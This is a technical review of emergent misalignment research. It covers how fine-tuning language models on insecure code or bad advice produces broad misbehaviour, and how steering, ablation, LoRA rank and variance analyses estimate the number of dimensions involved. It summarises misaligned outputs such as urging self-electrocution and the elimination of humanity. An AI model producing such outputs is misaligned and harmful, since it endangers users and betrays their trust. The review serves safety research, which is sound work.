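# Estimating how many dimensions encode misalignment in fine-tuned language models

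## Emergent misalignment and the meanings of "number of dimensions"

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, and developers usually expect it to change how the model handles that speciality and little else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security holes. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model recommended self-electrocution to users, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

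How often this happens depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Secure code did not produce it either, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). These results suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself, but this is less well supported in smaller open models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 400 answers from each fine-tuned model, the educational version produced, if anything, more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than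 the insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

### How a judge model scores misalignment

All these percentages come from a judge, a second language model that rates each free-form answer for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. Typically an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. In the judge prompts from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an alignment score of 0 means complete misalignment with human values, and a coherence score of 0 means nonsense. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and without the coherence condition, gibberish with a low alignment score would count as misaligned.

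The misalignment rate is the share of sampled answers that meet both conditions, but studies use different denominators. Betley and colleagues divide by the coherent answers only. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, divide by all answers, which gives a lower rate. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, and sampled 400 answers. The rate was 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all of them. The criteria vary too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, require a coherence score of at least 70. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, resample incoherent answers and use a stricter rubric, under which an expressed desire for more power counts only if the answer is also malicious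 or promotes something illegal or unethical.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how much such choices matter by re-scoring one fixed set of answers. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. The threshold rule can matter because a judge may use few distinct scores. Nadaf's used only about ten for alignment, so a cut at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of coherent answers scored as misaligned, and after training on scatological themes 4.5% did. A rate of a few per cent therefore means little without a benign fine-tune to compare it with.

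### Organisms trained on bad advice

An organism is a model that researchers fine-tune to be misaligned so that they can study it. Fine-tuning open models on insecure code produces weak organisms. Domingues and colleagues did this with eight open models and measured an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. However, the same models became noticeably more discriminatory on a test designed to measure discrimination.

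Later work relies more on three datasets that Edward Turner and colleagues released in 2025: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Drake and Eberstadt describe the medical set as free-text answers that recommend harmful courses of action in response to health questions, with a matched set of good answers as a control. They call such data overt, because the harm is visible in the text, and insecure code covert. With full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they found that 22.1% of all answers were misaligned after bad medical advice, 1.0% after good medical advice and 0.1% after insecure code. On a 3-billion-parameter model, about a tenth of that size, Haseeb and Tahir still found misalignment rates of 26.8% for medical, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports data, each out of 1,344 answers and with their coherence floor of 70.

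The effect is not limited to these three subjects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in each field produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not.

The advice organisms' high misalignment rates are useful for studying a model's internals, because the usual methods need a supply of misaligned answers. One of Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tuning runs produced too few of them to estimate anything. However, two models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in different ways, so a count of dimensions taken from one need not describe the other. Domingues and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model on eight separate behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and abusive content, and compared pairs of models with identical rates on the eight standard questions. The median gap on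 whichever behaviour differed most was 0.28 on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable shift, compared with 0.07 from resampling the questions alone.

### Directions, steering and ablation

Haseeb and Tahir credit a 2025 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues with finding that independently fine-tuned misaligned models contain similar directions associated with misalignment, and that intervening on these directions suppresses misalignment across models. This finding prompted much of the work on counting dimensions. The number matters because developers can monitor a few dimensions and remove them without retraining, whereas removing a change spread over many dimensions risks damaging everything else the model does, as *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) argues.

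The dimensions are those of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to at every token (a word or piece of a word). In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct this vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. A direction is a unit vector in that space and counts as one dimension. The activation along a direction *d* is the dot product *h* · *d*, where *h* is the residual stream at some layer and token.

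Most studies find their direction by subtraction. Haseeb and Tahir's version is representative. They took 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, averaged the residual stream over the tokens of every answer, and computed at each layer

*v* = (average over misaligned answers) − (average over aligned answers), *d* = *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The result, *d*, is the mean-difference direction. It captures whatever separates the two groups on average, which Haseeb and Tahir caution may include subject matter or style. Nadaf tried to keep content out of the contrast by having the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the words of the answer are the same, any difference in activation reflects how the model represents the speaker. This method also requires no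 misaligned model, so Nadaf could extract the directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model writes its answer, so *h* becomes *h* + α*d*. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) scales α relative to the typical length of the residual-stream vector at the layer, while Wang and colleagues raise the strength until 10% of answers become incoherent. Nadaf steered the untouched 14-billion-parameter model with a vector from the reckless-speaker contrast at five increasing strengths, and the misalignment rates were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% on the usual thresholds. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any strength. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports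 that vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure data induced broad misalignment, while vectors from secure fine-tuning had no comparable effect.

Ablation is the reverse operation. It projects the direction out, so that *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*, which sets the activation along *d* to exactly zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged. A whole subspace, meaning all combinations of a set of directions, can be ablated the same way. Nadaf ablated a small subspace at three layers throughout the fine-tuning of an organism, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%; ablating a random subspace of equal size left it at 27.5%. But the organism also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, with adherence falling from 90% to zero. Nadaf therefore leaves open whether the ablation removed misalignment in particular or the model's capacity to represent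 a bad character at all.

### Five quantities with one name

A claim that emergent misalignment is one-dimensional could rest on any of five measurements, which need not agree.

One meaning is the installation rank, the smallest rank of weight update that produces misalignment. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) limits the change in each weight matrix to a fixed number of independent directions, and that number is its rank. Domingues and colleagues, summarising the 2025 organism studies, report that a single adapter of rank 1 is enough. The rank limits what the adapter can write at one place in the network, but later layers process what it writes and can spread it over many directions in their activations.

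The sufficiency count is the number of directions that steering needs in order to induce misalignment. It is hard for this count to exceed one, because adding fixed multiples of two directions, α*d*₁ + β*d*₂, is the same as adding a single vector. So if any fixed shift at a given layer induces misalignment, one direction is enough to induce it. A sufficiency count of one shows that misalignment can be steered, but it is very weak evidence about how many directions carry it. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions of which few are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million entries they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most in the misaligned models, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Each of the ten pushes GPT-4o towards misalignment when added and reduces it in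 the misaligned models when subtracted. At least ten directions are therefore each sufficient, though they may partly overlap.

The removal count is the number of directions that researchers must ablate before the misalignment rate falls to the original model's level. They usually find these directions one at a time by computing the mean-difference direction, ablating it, collecting the remaining misaligned answers, and repeating. Nadaf's figure of 0.0% comes from blocking the subspace during training, which is a different test from ablating it after training.

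To get the variance count, researchers collect activations without intervening on the model, find the principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most), and count how many are needed to account for a chosen share of the variance. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* finds that in agents that act on images as well as text, the top ten components account for 60 to 70% of the variance in activations on misaligned answers. But misaligned answers also differ from one another in topic and wording, so some of those ten components may have nothing to do with misalignment.

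The last meaning is the cone dimension, which researchers developed for refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A cone is the set of all combinations of some directions with non-negative coefficients, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in it. The cone dimension of a behaviour is the dimension of the largest cone in which every direction induces that behaviour. It is not enough for several directions to each induce the behaviour, because a mixture of them may not.

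### A toy case with two directions

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer whenever its activation along either of two perpendicular directions, *u* and *v*, exceeds 0.5. Of 100 misaligned answers, 60 have an activation of 1 along *u* only, 20 have 1 along *v* only, and 20 have 1 along both. Aligned answers have an activation of 0 along both.

Steering along *u* by anything more than 0.5 turns every aligned answer into a misaligned one. The sufficiency count is one.

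Removal gives a different result. Of the 100 misaligned answers, 80 have *u* and 40 have *v*, so their average is 0.8 along *u* and 0.4 along *v*. The aligned average is zero, so the difference is (0.8, 0.4). Dividing by its length, 0.894, gives the mean-difference direction (0.894, 0.447). Ablating this direction has the following effect.

| Misaligned answers | Activation along (*u*, *v*) | After ablation | Still misaligned? |
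|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | no |
| 20 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | no |
| 20 | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) | yes |

The 20 answers that depended on *v* alone stay misaligned because the mean-difference direction is closer to *u*, the more common cause, so ablating it removes only a fifth of their activation along *v*. The second round uses these 20 answers, which now all lie at (−0.4, 0.8), and gives a new direction of (−0.447, 0.894), perpendicular to the first. Ablating both directions removes the whole plane and leaves no misaligned answers, so the removal count is two.

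That figure depends on the procedure as much as on the model. Ablating a single direction, the exact diagonal (0.707, 0.707), would have been enough, because it leaves the *u*-only answers at (0.5, −0.5) and the *v*-only answers at (−0.5, 0.5), which is at the threshold but not over it. Any other angle fails, and with a threshold of 0.49 no single direction works at all. Still, the example shows that repeated mean-difference ablation can return a larger number than a search over all directions would. The result also depends on the mixture of answers. Had 40 answers used *u* only and 40 *v* only, the mean-difference direction would have been the diagonal, and a researcher using the same procedure would have stopped after one round.

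The remaining counts also differ from one another. An update that writes only along *u* installs misalignment, so the installation rank is one. The leading principal component accounts for 82% of the variance of the 100 misaligned answers around their mean, so the variance count is one if a researcher requires 80% of the variance and two if they require 90%. Every non-negative mixture of *u* and *v* crosses the threshold if the push is strong enough, so the cone of steering directions has dimension two.

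Much of this follows from the "or" in the rule. If misalignment required high activation along both *u* and *v*, ablating *u* alone would remove it, so the removal count would drop to one. Steering along *u* alone would no longer cause misalignment, but steering along the diagonal still would, so the sufficiency count would stay at one.

Real models show a gap like the one in the toy case. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, and 2.83% of all answers became misaligned, against about 1.1% for random directions. They also ablated a Qwen2.5-32B organism's own mean-difference direction in a band of layers. The organism had been trained on bad medical advice, and the ablation cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random control stayed near 22%. Adding one direction was therefore enough to induce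 some misalignment, but ablating one left the organism with almost half its original rate.

A second direction, like *v*, would explain the remainder, but so would incomplete ablation, since layers outside the band can write the same direction back in. Ablating that direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, though it also reduced coherence somewhat, which suggests that incomplete ablation is at least part of the explanation. Nadaf's result at 14 billion parameters is ambiguous in the same way. Ablating the subspace from a finished organism while it wrote its answers removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17 to 52%), but the experiment could not show whether the rest came from other directions or remained because the intervention was weak.

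## The rank of the weight update that produces misalignment

The installation rank is the easiest of the five counts to measure because the experimenter sets it by fixing the rank of an adapter. The experimenter then fine-tunes a model on harmful data and checks whether broad misalignment appears. Rank 1 is often enough, but whether this means misalignment is one-dimensional depends on what a rank-1 adapter does to the model.

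### The arithmetic of a rank-1 adapter

A language model's layers consist largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector *x* into an output *Wx*. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and trains a small addition to it. At rank 1 the addition is the product of two vectors, *b* and *a*, with a fixed multiplier *s* that the researcher chooses. The output becomes

(*W* + *s b a*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + *s*(*a* · *x*)*b*.

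The dot product *a* · *x* is a single number, so the adapter always adds a multiple of *b*, and the input determines only the multiple. For example, if *b* = (3, 4), *a* = (1, 0, −1) and *s* = 2, then for the input (2, 5, 1), *a* · *x* is 1 and the adapter adds (6, 8). For (0, 7, 3), *a* · *x* is −3 and the adapter adds (−18, −24), which points in the opposite direction. For (4, 1, 4), *a* · *x* is zero and the adapter adds nothing.

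A rank-1 adapter steers the model with a strength, *a* · *x*, that varies by token, while ordinary steering uses the same strength α at every token. If *a* · *x* is roughly the same on all text, the adapter is a steering vector stored in the weights.

Trained adapters can come close to this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined fine-tuned models that apply what their training data implies to unrelated questions. It compared the vectors an adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 (the same direction) or −1 (opposite directions), so the adapter was adding one direction, forwards or backwards. These were not misalignment tasks, so the result shows only that training can arrive at such a solution.

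An adapter of rank *r* adds *s*[(*a*₁ · *x*)*b*₁ + … + (*a*ᵣ · *x*)*b*ᵣ], a sum of *r* fixed vectors that are each weighted according to the input *x*, so its additions stay within an *r*-dimensional subspace of the matrix's output. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which full fine-tuning produced updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters.

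### One written direction, several dimensions

Rank describes a single weight matrix, and a model has hundreds of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, each of the 48 layers writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one in its attention block and one in its feed-forward block. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix can therefore write up to 96 directions into the stream. Using a single rank-1 adapter in the whole network is a much tighter constraint, although both setups are called "rank 1".

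It also matters which matrix the adapter changes. If it changes the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's output, *b* is a direction in the residual stream. But Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, adapted the query and value matrices in the attention block, where each of many heads gathers information from earlier tokens with its own weights. A rank-1 change to the value matrix passes through every head separately, and each head can write it to the residual stream in a different direction and at a different strength. A change to the query matrix alters which tokens a head reads, so its effect depends on the text.

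Even if an adapter writes only one direction, the non-linear layers that follow can spread the change over several dimensions. In an invented example, the residual stream has four coordinates and the adapter adds 1 to the first coordinate on every text. The next layer has two neurons. One adds to coordinate 3 the amount by which coordinate 1 plus coordinate 2 exceeds 1. The other adds to coordinate 4 the amount by which coordinate 1 minus coordinate 2 exceeds 1. Before fine-tuning, coordinate 1 is always 0 and coordinate 2 is 1, 0 or −1 depending on the text, so neither neuron fires.

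| Coordinate 2 | Change at the adapter | Change after the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| −1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

A researcher who counts the dimensions of the change at the adapter finds one. One layer later the same change spans three.

### Organisms with a single adapter or a single vector

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, once with a single rank-1 adapter and once with rank-32 adapters on every matrix they targeted. Both models became misaligned by the usual thresholds, measured on 50 answers to each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions.

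The two versions differed in α, a scaling constant that the researcher picks, as well as in rank. Standard LoRA sets the multiplier *s* to α/*r*, so α = 256 at rank 1 would give a multiplier of 256, while α = 64 at rank 32 would give 2. The rank-1 result therefore shows that one gated direction is enough when the training recipe allows a large update along it, but not that an ordinary recipe would work at rank 1.

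Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors, which the 2025 organism work had reported when misalignment set in. They found one at about step 200 of the first training phase, but it did not line up with the misalignment rate, and later phases had many peaks whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The comparison is loose, since they appear to have compared the single adapter's turn with the misalignment curve of the rank-32 runs. Still, it does not support the idea that training settles on one misalignment direction at an identifiable moment.

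The steering experiments showed that misalignment does not require any change to the weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* projected mean-difference vectors onto *k*-dimensional subspaces before adding them to the residual stream of Qwen3.5-27B, and misalignment rose as *k* grew. The paper concludes that the harmful part of the vector is approximately low-rank, but the rise also means that the first few components did not produce the whole effect. A projected vector is still one vector whatever *k* is, so the experiment measures how many components it takes to rebuild an effective steering vector, not how many directions the model uses.

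However, adding a misalignment direction during training does not seem to leave the model misaligned afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-7B towards its misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code, and the resulting model was no more misaligned than one steered with a random vector. They infer that broad misalignment depends on the structure of the weight update and cannot come from a shift along one direction. This seems too strong, because training is less likely to build the shift into the weights when the experimenter already supplies it, and insecure code hardly misaligns the 7B model under any method.

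The reverse experiment is more informative. Steering the same model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7% of all answers, averaged over three training runs, while steering with random vectors gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4%. This is consistent with the weights learning to compensate for what the steering subtracts. It also suggests that the direction probably plays a role in how training produces misalignment.

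### The rank ladder

If misalignment needs only one direction, raising the rank should leave it unchanged or make it easier to produce. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks, with one training run and 800 answers per rank. The first column of rates is calculated over all answers, and the second over only coherent answers written in prose. Both use the usual thresholds.

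| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Misalignment fell by a factor of eight as the rank rose. Models trained on code at higher ranks answer more of the questions with code, which the judge cannot score as broad misalignment in the same way. The prose column corrects for this, and the decline remains. The gap between rank 1 and rank 64 is too large for sampling error to explain, but neighbouring ranks differ by little more than sampling error, and with one run per rank it is hard to say how smooth the decline is.

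Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too few degrees of freedom to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so the model instead adopts a general bad character it already represents, which also writes somewhat insecure code. A higher-rank adapter, they suggest, has room to learn the skill itself. In support of this, the share of insecure code rose with rank, though unevenly (1.4%, 3.2%, 1.4% and 5.4%).

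Repeating the ladder on the 7B and 14B models of the same family gave misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. For insecure code, the 32B model has an installation rank of one, and the smaller models have none because no rank tested produced much misalignment. But Rao and colleagues did misalign the 14B model with a single rank-1 adapter trained on financial advice, so the installation rank depends on both the model and the dataset.

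### An opposite trend in smaller models

Nghiem and colleagues found that misalignment rose with rank. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) on three datasets that included insecure code and bad medical advice, with one run for each combination of model, dataset and rank. The pooled misalignment rates at ranks 4, 16 and 128 were 7%, 23% and 29% respectively. Their rate is the share of answers scoring below 30 for alignment, after excluding code, refusals and incoherent text. This measure tends to give higher figures than Drake and Eberstadt's.

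| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |

The scaling rule may confound any such comparison. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the standard multiplier α/*r* shrinks the effective update as the rank grows, and the best learning rate can also shift with rank. Nghiem and colleagues used α = 64, so if they held it fixed, the multiplier fell from 16 at rank 4 to 0.5 at rank 128. That would work against their trend, which makes the trend harder to dismiss. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that divides α by √*r* and is meant to keep the update's size stable. But if they kept α at 64, as they did elsewhere, their multiplier still fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64, which could account for part of their decline.

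A more likely reason for the disagreement is the training data. Bad medical advice openly contains the harm, so an adapter that learns the data better may also become more misaligned. Insecure code is less related to the topics of the evaluation questions, and learning it well may mean learning something specific to code. Nghiem and colleagues also trained on only 1,000 examples, so their rank 4 adapters may not have learned much yet. Nobody has trained one large model on both datasets across the same range of ranks, which would separate these explanations. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that they did not train LoRA on bad medical advice at 32B and that its effect there is only a prediction of their account.

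### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

One might expect full fine-tuning to behave like LoRA at a very high rank. The misalignment rates on insecure code fit this expectation. Drake and Eberstadt measured 0.3% after full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, against 3.4% for rank-32 LoRA, and the gap held across four training seeds. Changing the learning rate or training for up to three epochs made little difference. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at the eight points they checked during training, so the fully fine-tuned model did not become misaligned and then recover. Penalising large changes to the weights did not produce misalignment either.

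Drake and Eberstadt call their mean-difference direction the persona axis because they interpret it as the model's representation of a bad character. They measured how much of each weight update lies along this axis, relative to a random update of the same size. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code. Only the LoRA update on insecure code is clearly concentrated on the axis.

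An overlap of 3.7 times chance is still small. This model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction captures about 1/√5,120, or 1.4%, of a vector's length. An update with 3.7 times that overlap has about 5% of its length along the persona axis, or less if the measure uses squared lengths.

The average change in the residual stream caused by fine-tuning had a cosine similarity with the persona axis of +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. Squaring 0.17 gives 0.03, so even in the rank-1 model about 97% of the squared length of the shift lay off the axis. Most of the rest probably has nothing to do with misalignment. In the rank-32 run, the shift had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the direction from the instruction-tuned model back to its untuned base, which accounts for 56% of its squared length, and fine-tuning on secure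 code produced the same movement. The small share on the persona axis is therefore not evidence of additional misalignment dimensions, but it shows that a rank-1 change in the weights is far from a one-dimensional change in the activations.

The negative sign under full fine-tuning is robust, averaging −0.07 over four seeds, and no LoRA rank produced it. Drake and Eberstadt therefore reject the view that full fine-tuning is LoRA with unlimited rank. But full fine-tuning on *secure* code also moved the model against the axis, by about the same amount. The reversal comes from the training method, so it cannot by itself explain why insecure code failed to misalign the model.

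Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. On bad medical advice, it produces about 22% misaligned answers at 32B and about 24% at 7B. Nghiem and colleagues found rates of 17 to 37% in all 24 full fine-tuning runs on risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice. Wang and colleagues reported that even insecure code misaligned GPT-4o under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that the code data lies closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but they cannot measure this in a closed model.

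### Truncating a full update

Training at rank 1 shows what a low-rank update can do. To find out how much of a higher-rank update is needed to produce misalignment, one can train without limiting the rank and then truncate the update. Singular value decomposition splits any change to a weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by size, and keeping the largest *R* pieces gives the closest approximation of rank *R*.

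Drake and Eberstadt applied this to their full fine-tune on insecure code to check whether the rest of the update was masking a low-rank misaligned component. The misalignment rates were inconclusive, because some truncated models reached up to 1.5% but the secure-code control rose by the same amount. The activations gave a clearer result. The shift pointed away from the persona axis at every *R*, with a cosine of −0.12 for the single largest piece and −0.08 for the whole update. This suggests that there is no hidden misaligned component, at least among the largest pieces.

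The same procedure worked on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose steadily with *R* and levelled off near the full update's 22%, while the good-advice control stayed near zero. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the medical update is distributed over many dimensions, but this may overstate the number that matter for misalignment. Truncation keeps the pieces that change the weights most, and much of that change may concern medical vocabulary or answer style. A small piece that matters for misalignment would be included only at a high *R*, after many larger, irrelevant ones. The result shows that misalignment is not confined to the few largest pieces of this update, but it does not identify the smallest set that would produce it.

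### Why training prefers the general solution

A fine-tuned model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay aligned otherwise. In the rank-1 formula, this narrow solution would need the gate, *a* · *x*, to be large on medical questions and close to zero on everything else. The training data contain only medical questions, so the loss (the error that training minimises) does not penalise a gate that is open everywhere. This explains why training can reach the general solution, but not why it should favour it.

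Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues. Drake and Eberstadt summarise the same work as showing that broad misalignment is the solution with the lower training loss. They add that Soligo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 14B model trained on openly harmful advice, so the comparison does not cover the insecure-code case, where Drake and Eberstadt found a narrow solution.

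Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution and did not find one. In their LoRA runs on several models, misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the rate so that training might leave one solution and reach another. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest such advantage was small and shrank as they added evaluation samples, as noise would. They varied only the schedule and used only LoRA, so a different training method might still lead to a narrow solution.

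Full fine-tuning on insecure code seems to be such a method. Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changes when they push the model's activations along the persona axis. Before fine-tuning, a push towards misalignment lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so the push no longer helped. This fits their account, in which the general bad character is a shortcut for an adapter with too little capacity to learn the skill directly. However, the initial slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the initial benefit was not specific to insecure code.

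The same measurement on the other fully fine-tuned models gave slopes with magnitudes of 0.106 for extreme-sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. Their misalignment rates were 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. Insecure code had a slope magnitude of 0.004 and a misalignment rate of 0.1%, so both measures rank the four datasets in the same order. Two rankings of four items match by chance once in 24 times, and each point is a single training run, so this is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds up, how far misalignment spreads depends on whether the general direction still reduces the loss at the end of training.

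### Does rank 1 imply one dimension?

The installation rank is a minimum. A successful rank-1 adapter shows that a rank-1 update can produce misalignment in a particular model on particular data. Other updates may produce it in other ways, and the rank ladder suggests that limiting the rank influences which solution training finds. If low rank makes the model fall back on a general bad character, then a rank-1 organism shows the effect of that constraint, and organisms trained without it may differ.

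Organisms with a single rank-1 adapter have a further problem, because ablating one direction is bound to undo the fine-tuning. If the adapter adds *s*(*a* · *x*)*b* to the residual stream at some layer, ablating *b* immediately afterwards removes that term exactly. Later layers then receive what the original model would have sent them, except for the original activation along *b*. The removal count therefore cannot exceed one, and finding a single direction there only confirms how the researcher built the organism. By the same argument, the count cannot exceed *r* for one adapter of rank *r*, so organisms with larger updates are a better test.

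The rank-1 result may well carry over to larger updates if they contain the same misalignment direction along with changes that do not matter. Nghiem and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared the shift in activations across ranks and found cosine similarities of 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16 and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. Full fine-tuning on harmful advice, which does not limit the rank, also matched LoRA, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 and no run below 0.91.

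However, those cosines compare vectors of only seven numbers. Nghiem and colleagues recorded each shift as its components along directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and discarded the rest of the residual stream. Two updates could look identical in this space while differing in thousands of other dimensions. In Llama and Gemma, even fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though less far, so the shared direction is not specific to misalignment. Finding out whether larger updates use additional misalignment directions requires examining the activations of the model organisms that carry them.

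## Counting dimensions by variance and by overlap between subspaces

The most direct way to examine an organism's activations is to count the directions along which they vary. This takes little compute because it needs only a collection of activations and some linear algebra, with no steering or ablation. Without those interventions, however, it cannot show which of the directions cause misalignment.

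### From activations to a spectrum

Suppose a researcher records one residual-stream vector for each of *N* answers, at the last token or averaged over tokens, and subtracts the average of all the vectors from each. Stacking the results as rows gives a matrix *H* with *N* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the width of the residual stream. Singular value decomposition, which the truncation experiments applied to weight updates, works on this matrix too:

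*H* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ.

The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂, … in the residual stream, and Σ holds the nonnegative singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The squared activations of all *N* answers along *v*ᵢ sum to σᵢ², so the variance along that direction is λᵢ = σᵢ²/*N*. The variance is largest along *v*₁, and among directions perpendicular to *v*₁ it is largest along *v*₂. These directions are the principal components, and the list of variances λ₁, λ₂, … is the spectrum.

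There are two common ways to turn a spectrum into a number of dimensions. The explained variance of the first *k* components is

ρ(*k*) = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

and a researcher who picks a threshold, often 90 or 95%, reports the smallest *k* that reaches it. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, it equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and *d* when the variance is the same along every direction.

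A spectrum of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a total of 10, so the first component explains 60% of the variance, the first two 80% and the first three 90%. The count is one at a 60% threshold, three at 90% and four at 95%. The participation ratio is 10² / (36 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 100/42, or about 2.4, which means the variance is about as concentrated as it would be if two or three directions shared it equally.

The two methods can disagree far more than this when a spectrum has a long tail. Suppose one component has a variance of 50 and 500 others have a variance of 0.1 each. The total is 100, and reaching 90% takes 401 components, but the participation ratio is 10,000/2,505, or about 4, because the small variances add almost nothing to the denominator once they are squared. It therefore helps to report several numbers, as *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) does by giving the counts at 90, 95, 99 and 99.9% along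 with the participation ratio.

### Subtracting the average

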